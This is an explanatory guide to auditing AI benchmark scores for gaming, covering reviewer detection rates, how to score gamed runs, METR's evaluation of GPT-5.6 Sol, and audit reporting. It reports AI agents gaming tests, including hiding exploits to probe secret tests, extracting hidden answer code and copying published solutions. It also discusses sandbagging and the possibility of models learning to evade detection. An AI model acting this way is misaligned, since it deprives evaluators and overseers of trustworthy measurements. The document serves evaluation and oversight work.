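By the same formula, if a perfect reviewer finds nothing in 50 runs, gaming could still affect up to 5.8 percent of all runs, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the reviewer who recognises 40 percent of gamed runs, the limit is 14.5 percent. Someone who reports that "a manual review of 50 runs found no cheating" should therefore also state how good the reviewer is at finding it.

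Reading more runs helps only if the reviewer has some chance of recognising the exploits in them. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of exploit, and the reviewer always recognises two and never recognises the other three. On average, the reviewer detects 40 percent of exploits. But if an agent uses only a kind the reviewer doesn't recognise, the reviewer will find nothing, however many runs they read. Adding a second reviewer with different knowledge then helps far more than enlarging the sample.

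### What helps a reviewer who is not an expert

Access to code and logs has the most direct experimental support, although Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested it with an LLM judge, not people. A casual reviewer who can't interpret the files should still insist on receiving them so that someone else can check them. The logs have to include abandoned attempts as well as the run behind the final score, or the submitter can leave out the other 19 versions of the arithmetic model.

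An expert can help many casual reviewers at once by stating the plausible range of results in advance. For the arithmetic model, the expert might write before the agent starts that comparable models have never exceeded 50 percent after ten hours of training, and that any higher score needs investigation. Even a reviewer who knows nothing about language models would then know to investigate a score of 58 percent. Writing down the range first also prevents anyone from stretching it to fit an exciting result. Reviewers should not automatically reject a score outside the range, since a real breakthrough would fall there too. None of the studies above tested this remedy on human reviewers, and it cannot catch a false but plausible score, like the 66 percent on an invented dataset.

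Yes-or-no checks are useful if a reviewer can answer them from the files without specialist judgment. For the arithmetic model, the list might include:

- Does the results file contain exactly 200 scored answers?
- Does every score in the report also appear in the log?
- Does the log show only one scoring run on the test questions?
- Did the agent choose the final model before that run?
- Did the reviewer get the answer key from someone other than the submitter?

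A "no" or "cannot tell" does not prove gaming, but it gives the reviewer a specific question to pass on.

A vague question is much less useful. When Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only whether each paper was an AI fabrication, it flagged 98 percent of the invented papers but also 84 percent of the real ones. They also added this question to the ordinary review form for 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share accepted at the strict threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. The acceptance figures appear to combine real and invented papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved. Even so, asking reviewers about integrity did not make their scores stricter.

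Trials with human reviewers do not settle whether narrow checks work better. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their studies, but this outcome does not measure how well reviewers detect gaming.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed more often on whether a criticism was correct (86 percent) than on how significant it was on a three-level scale (60 percent). Two people agree by chance more often when there are only two answers, so these percentages alone don't show that yes-or-no questions produce better agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was about the same for both questions (0.28 and 0.31), but another such measure was much higher for the yes-or-no question.

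An auditor can measure what a reviewer is able to detect by planting known flaws, and Schroter and colleagues showed that this is practical with hundreds of people. The auditor can mix known gamed runs with known honest ones, give them to the reviewer unlabeled, and count the missed cases and false alarms. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 gamed runs, the estimated detection rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percent. If the reviewer catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 31 to 50 percent. The auditor should include several kinds of exploit and report the results for each, because a reviewer can do well on average and still miss every exploit of one kind.

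Such tests might also serve as training. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts but does not test the idea. The evidence for short training courses is modest. In one trial described by Cochrane, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. This may be the same BMJ trial that Schroter and colleagues analysed, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

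A casual reviewer needs a rule for when to call an expert, because someone who does not recognise an exploit will not know to ask for help. The rule could require an expert whenever a score falls outside the stated range, a yes-or-no check fails, or two reviewers disagree. Jiang and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a similar rule for conferences, under which a paper with an integrity concern cannot be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the concern.

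The expert should also read a random sample of the runs that the casual reviewer did not flag. Suppose agents gamed 30 of 1,000 runs, and the casual reviewer recognises 40 percent of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 4 percent of the honest ones. The reviewer then flags 12 gamed runs and about 39 honest ones, and misses 18 gamed runs. If an expert who recognises every gamed run reads the 51 flagged runs and 150 of the other 949, the chance of finding at least one of the 18 is about 96 percent. The expert reads about 200 runs instead of 1,000, which matters to an organiser who receives thousands of submissions, as OpenAI did in Parameter Golf.

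## Scoring and reporting a result once gaming is found

An auditor who has confirmed that an agent gamed some of its runs still has to give the agent a score. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 40, and that 15 of those passes turn out to be gamed. The other 25 are honest. The auditor has five options:

| Treatment of the 15 gamed runs | Score | What it estimates | Usual bias |
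|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 40/100 = 40% | How often the agent gets past the grader | Overstates ability |
| Count as failures | 25/100 = 25% | How often the agent did honest work in this test | Understates ability |
| Discard | 25/85 = 29.4% | The pass rate in runs without gaming | Overstates ability if the agent cheats where it is stuck |
| Give the baseline score | 25% if doing nothing scores zero | The agent's contribution, if gamed work is worth nothing | Ignores honest progress in the gamed runs |
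| Rerun with the exploit closed | 31% if 6 of the 15 reruns pass | What the agent can do without the exploit | Gives the agent a second chance at some tasks |

### What each treatment assumes

The first three treatments differ only in what they assume about the 15 runs. If q is the share of them that the agent would have passed honestly, then

honest pass rate = (25 + 15q) / 100

Counting the runs as successes sets q at 1, and counting them as failures sets it at 0. Discarding them sets q at 25/85, which assumes that the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the other 85 runs.

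The best assumption depends on why the agent cheated. If it cheats only when it is stuck, q is close to zero. But some agents cheat on tasks they could have solved. In the test of SWE-bench Pro by Dan and colleagues, a model that lost access to GitHub still passed 68 percent of the tasks on which it had previously copied a published solution. With q at 0.68, the agent in the example would score 35.2 percent, so counting its gamed runs as failures would understate its ability by about ten points. Its score without cheating could even exceed 40 percent, because some of its 60 failed runs may have been unsuccessful attempts to cheat on tasks it could have solved.

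Discarding looks neutral, but it can change the mix of tasks. Suppose that half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent honestly passes 22 easy tasks and 3 hard ones, and all 15 gamed runs are on hard tasks. After the auditor discards them, the remaining 85 runs contain 50 easy tasks and only 35 hard ones. The auditor can correct for this by calculating the pass rate separately for each group and giving the groups equal weight:

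(22/50 + 3/35) / 2 = 26.3 percent

That is three percentage points below the 29.4 percent from simple discarding, and it may still be too high if the agent cheated on the hardest of the hard tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that honestly solves 25 tasks and cheats successfully on the other 75 would score 100 percent after discarding. Training a model to maximise such a score would reward it for cheating.

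When gaming is rare, the choice of treatment barely changes the score. If an agent legitimately passes 300 of 1,000 runs and games three more, its score is 30.3 percent if the gamed runs count as passes, 30.0 percent if they count as failures, and 30.1 percent if they are discarded. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs by hand when violations are rare, and building an LLM judge into the scoring to fail them automatically when they are common. The judge's false alarms lower the scores of agents that did not game, so a person should still check a sample of the runs it fails.

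Giving a gamed run the baseline score suits tests that measure improvement, such as PostTrainBench. Suppose the arithmetic model starts at 20 percent and three runs end at 44, 46 and a gamed 60 percent. The average is 50 percent as reported, 45 percent without the gamed run and 36.7 percent if that run gets the baseline score. Giving it zero would lower the average to 30 percent, as if the agent had wiped out the ability the model started with. But the baseline score can also be too generous. If an agent's training has lowered the model's score to 5 percent, the agent does better by submitting a forbidden model and getting caught, which earns it 20 percent, than by submitting its own work.

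A rerun replaces the assumption about q with a measurement, but rerunning only the gamed runs biases the score upward. Suppose an agent can solve each task honestly half the time and cheats whenever it gets stuck. Half of its runs are honest passes. If the auditor reruns the other half with the exploit closed, half of those pass too, and the total comes to 75 percent instead of the correct 50. The auditor should therefore rerun every task that offers the exploit, regardless of the first result.

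Unless there is money for such a rerun, the safest headline score is the one that counts gamed runs as failures, with the other two printed beside it. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. A second agent with 30 honest passes and no gaming trails the first by 30 to 40 if gamed runs count as successes, but leads it by 30 to 25 if they count as failures.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

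How gamed runs are treated matters far more for some metrics than for a pass rate. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon with the work of a new hire or an outside contractor, rather than that of a specialist in the middle of a familiar project.

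To calculate it, METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and b equal to 1, a model passes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

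The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 percent, and METR has few of them. METR (2026) revised its suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changing or removing some tasks that were easy to game. Even so, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model passes most of these 5, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond nearly all the data, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation.

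METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result then depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
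|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the model can look a little behind the leaders or far ahead of them, depending on the scoring rule.

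METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is well outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, presumably because the model had cheated in every attempt. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how well METR detected cheating. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is too high if METR missed some gamed passes, and too low if the model could have solved some of the gamed tasks honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

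METR's intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. Each one assumes a single scoring rule, so it leaves out how much the result would change under another. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would reasonably conclude that 71 hours was very unlikely, although METR obtained that figure from the same runs under a different rule. The interval is also wider than usual, as METR (2026) wrote in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

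In assessing risk, METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This evidence is weaker than a measurement, because the scores came from the developer and nobody can tell from a trend whether a particular model departs from it. But METR openly stated the basis for its judgment.

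Publishing one estimate and mentioning the others is enough when they all lead to the same decision, as they did in an earlier case. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of them as gaming. Counting those 14, fewer than 4 percent of the runs, as failures reduced the horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A much more generous calculation, which counted the gamed runs as successes and dropped seven tasks with suspected faults, gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below the level that would have worried METR.

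Longer tasks would make the horizon less dependent on extrapolation. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluators would still need a rule on cheating, because a model that games most of the new long tasks would cause the same problem.

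### Spending a limited budget

Few auditors can examine every submission as thoroughly as METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes sense to start with the benchmark, because one flaw there can affect every score, and auditors need to test the empty submission and the known correct solution only once. They can then run automated checks on every submission, read a selection themselves, and finally do reruns and rebuilds for a few.

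Suppose an organiser has 500 submissions and 200 hours of staff time. The hours per check below are invented, but the proportions are plausible:

| Check | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the benchmark and list what agents can access | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Rescore saved answers, compare them with the logs and run an LLM judge | 500 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Read the flagged run records | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
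| Read randomly chosen unflagged records | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Rebuild the artifact, close the exploits and measure again | 12 | 10 | 120 |

Full audits of only 20 submissions would use all 200 of the organiser's hours and leave the other 480 submissions unreviewed. The random sample takes time on records that nobody suspects, but it is the only part of this plan that tests the judge on the current submissions.

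The full audits should go first to claimed records and to results that someone is about to act on. A rough calculation helps with the rest. If p is the chance that a score is gamed, d the chance that a full audit would detect it, L the loss from acting on a false score and c the cost of the audit, then the audit is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

If undetected gaming would cause a loss of $100,000, an audit that costs $2,000 and detects 90 percent of gaming is worth paying for when the chance of gaming exceeds 2.2 percent. Record claims usually have a higher than average chance of gaming, and the loss is usually larger too because other people copy the method.

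### When to escalate and when to call an expert

An auditor should move a submission to the next, more expensive level of checking when any of these things happens:

- The score sets a record or falls outside the range that an expert wrote down in advance.
- The score jumps on one benchmark while related benchmarks hardly move.
- A recomputed score differs from the reported one by more than chance or a change of harness can explain.
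- Part of the run record is missing.
- The ranking or the decision changes with the treatment of gamed runs.
- Reviewers disagree, or they find behaviour that the rubric does not cover.

A hobbyist's experiment shows the value of the first trigger. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the model with a score of 88.8 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 91.9 when the model could divide its work among subagents. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes how, less than two months later, a hobbyist reached 94 percent with a home-made harness in which one agent supervised others, then discovered that the model had started to cheat. The harness may well have helped, since an earlier version had solved tasks that OpenAI's standard coding agent had failed. But a score above OpenAI's own best figure was a good reason to read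 the run records before reporting it.

Many findings do not require an expert. Anyone can see that a report gives 58 percent where the log shows 41, or that an agent opened a file the rules put off limits. An expert is needed when the verdict depends on normal practice in the field, such as whether a surprising method is a trick or a discovery, whether closing an exploit also removed something an honest agent needs, or whether an unusual speed is physically possible. For a disputed record, the organiser should choose an expert who does not compete in the same contest and ask for a written reason that others can examine.

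### What an audit report must state

A reader can judge an audited score only if the report contains at least the following:

- the exact model version, harness, prompt, effort setting and test set, with any internet access
- the checks that the auditors ran, and the relevant ones that they did not run
- who judged the runs, what the judges had access to, and who paid them
- how many known gamed runs each judge caught, and how many honest ones it wrongly flagged
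- the number of flagged and confirmed runs, how the auditors scored them, and the result under the other treatments
- the submitter's reply, and any control the submitter had over the text

Gaps in the first item are common. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading the run records that others had posted. After the discovery that agents could read later fixes in the project history on SWE-bench, outsiders also used the public logs to check how far this had affected the leaderboard. If the records contain private test questions, the auditor can publish a representative subset, along with the settings and the method of review.

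METR's reports are useful examples of how to state an evaluation's limits. In its summary of a test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it had ten business days of access, used five tasks, and did not assess the model's alignment or its compliance with Anthropic's own safety thresholds. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also listed the assurances it had accepted from OpenAI without verifying them, and reported that OpenAI had told it during testing about a bug that might have affected the results.

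Reporting needs particular care when the submitter can influence the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR secured the right to disclose redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers cannot check that evidence, but they can tell how much of the argument depends on it.

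For the agent with 100 runs, the core of a report might read:

> The agent passed 40 of 100 tasks in its developer's harness, without internet access. The auditors confirmed gaming in 15 passes and counted them as failures, which gives a score of 25 percent. The score is 40 percent if those runs count as successes and 29.4 percent if they are excluded. An LLM judge read all 100 run records, and two people read every flagged record and 20 unflagged ones. In a trial on the same benchmark, the judge caught 41 of 50 gamed runs and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest ones. The auditors did not rerun the agent with the exploit closed or search its training data. The developer accepts 13 of the findings and disputes the other two because it believes the agent opened the answer file only after finishing its work.

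A reader who sides with the developer on the two disputed runs can calculate a score of 27 percent. The auditors should send the developer their evidence before publication, because the developer may know of an innocent explanation. They should also record any verdict they change as a result.

### How to word a clean result

Auditors who find no gaming should report which exploits they looked for, what evidence they searched and how often their method catches known cases. Otherwise, "no gaming found" can mean that three people spent a week trying to break the benchmark, or that someone skimmed ten run records. For example, the report could read: "The auditors searched all 1,000 run records for web lookups of solutions, edits to test files and reads of the answer key, and confirmed none. Their judge had caught 80 percent of known cases of these three kinds. They did not check whether the model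 had memorised the questions."

If the judge catches 80 percent of gamed runs and its misses are independent, the probability that it would miss two gamed runs among the 1,000 is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The auditors can therefore be about 95 percent confident that there was at most one gamed run of the three kinds they tested. This limit does not cover kinds of gaming that the judge cannot recognise.

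METR reported a clean result along with the limits of its check when it examined whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance is the opposite of inflating a score but just as hard to rule out. A monitor flagged seven runs, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. METR reported that the same monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier test, called its sample very limited, and said it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been underperforming on purpose.

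A measured rate of gaming applies only to the opportunities to game that the test offered. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 77.9 percent of cases on CheatBench, while the testing company Gray Swan recorded a reward-hacking rate of 50.9 percent for the same model. A model with a rate near zero on one test could still game another.

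A fall in detected gaming from one model version to the next could reflect less gaming or better concealment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An auditor who reports a lower rate for a new version should also report a new test of the judge on gamed runs from that version, or state that nobody has done one.
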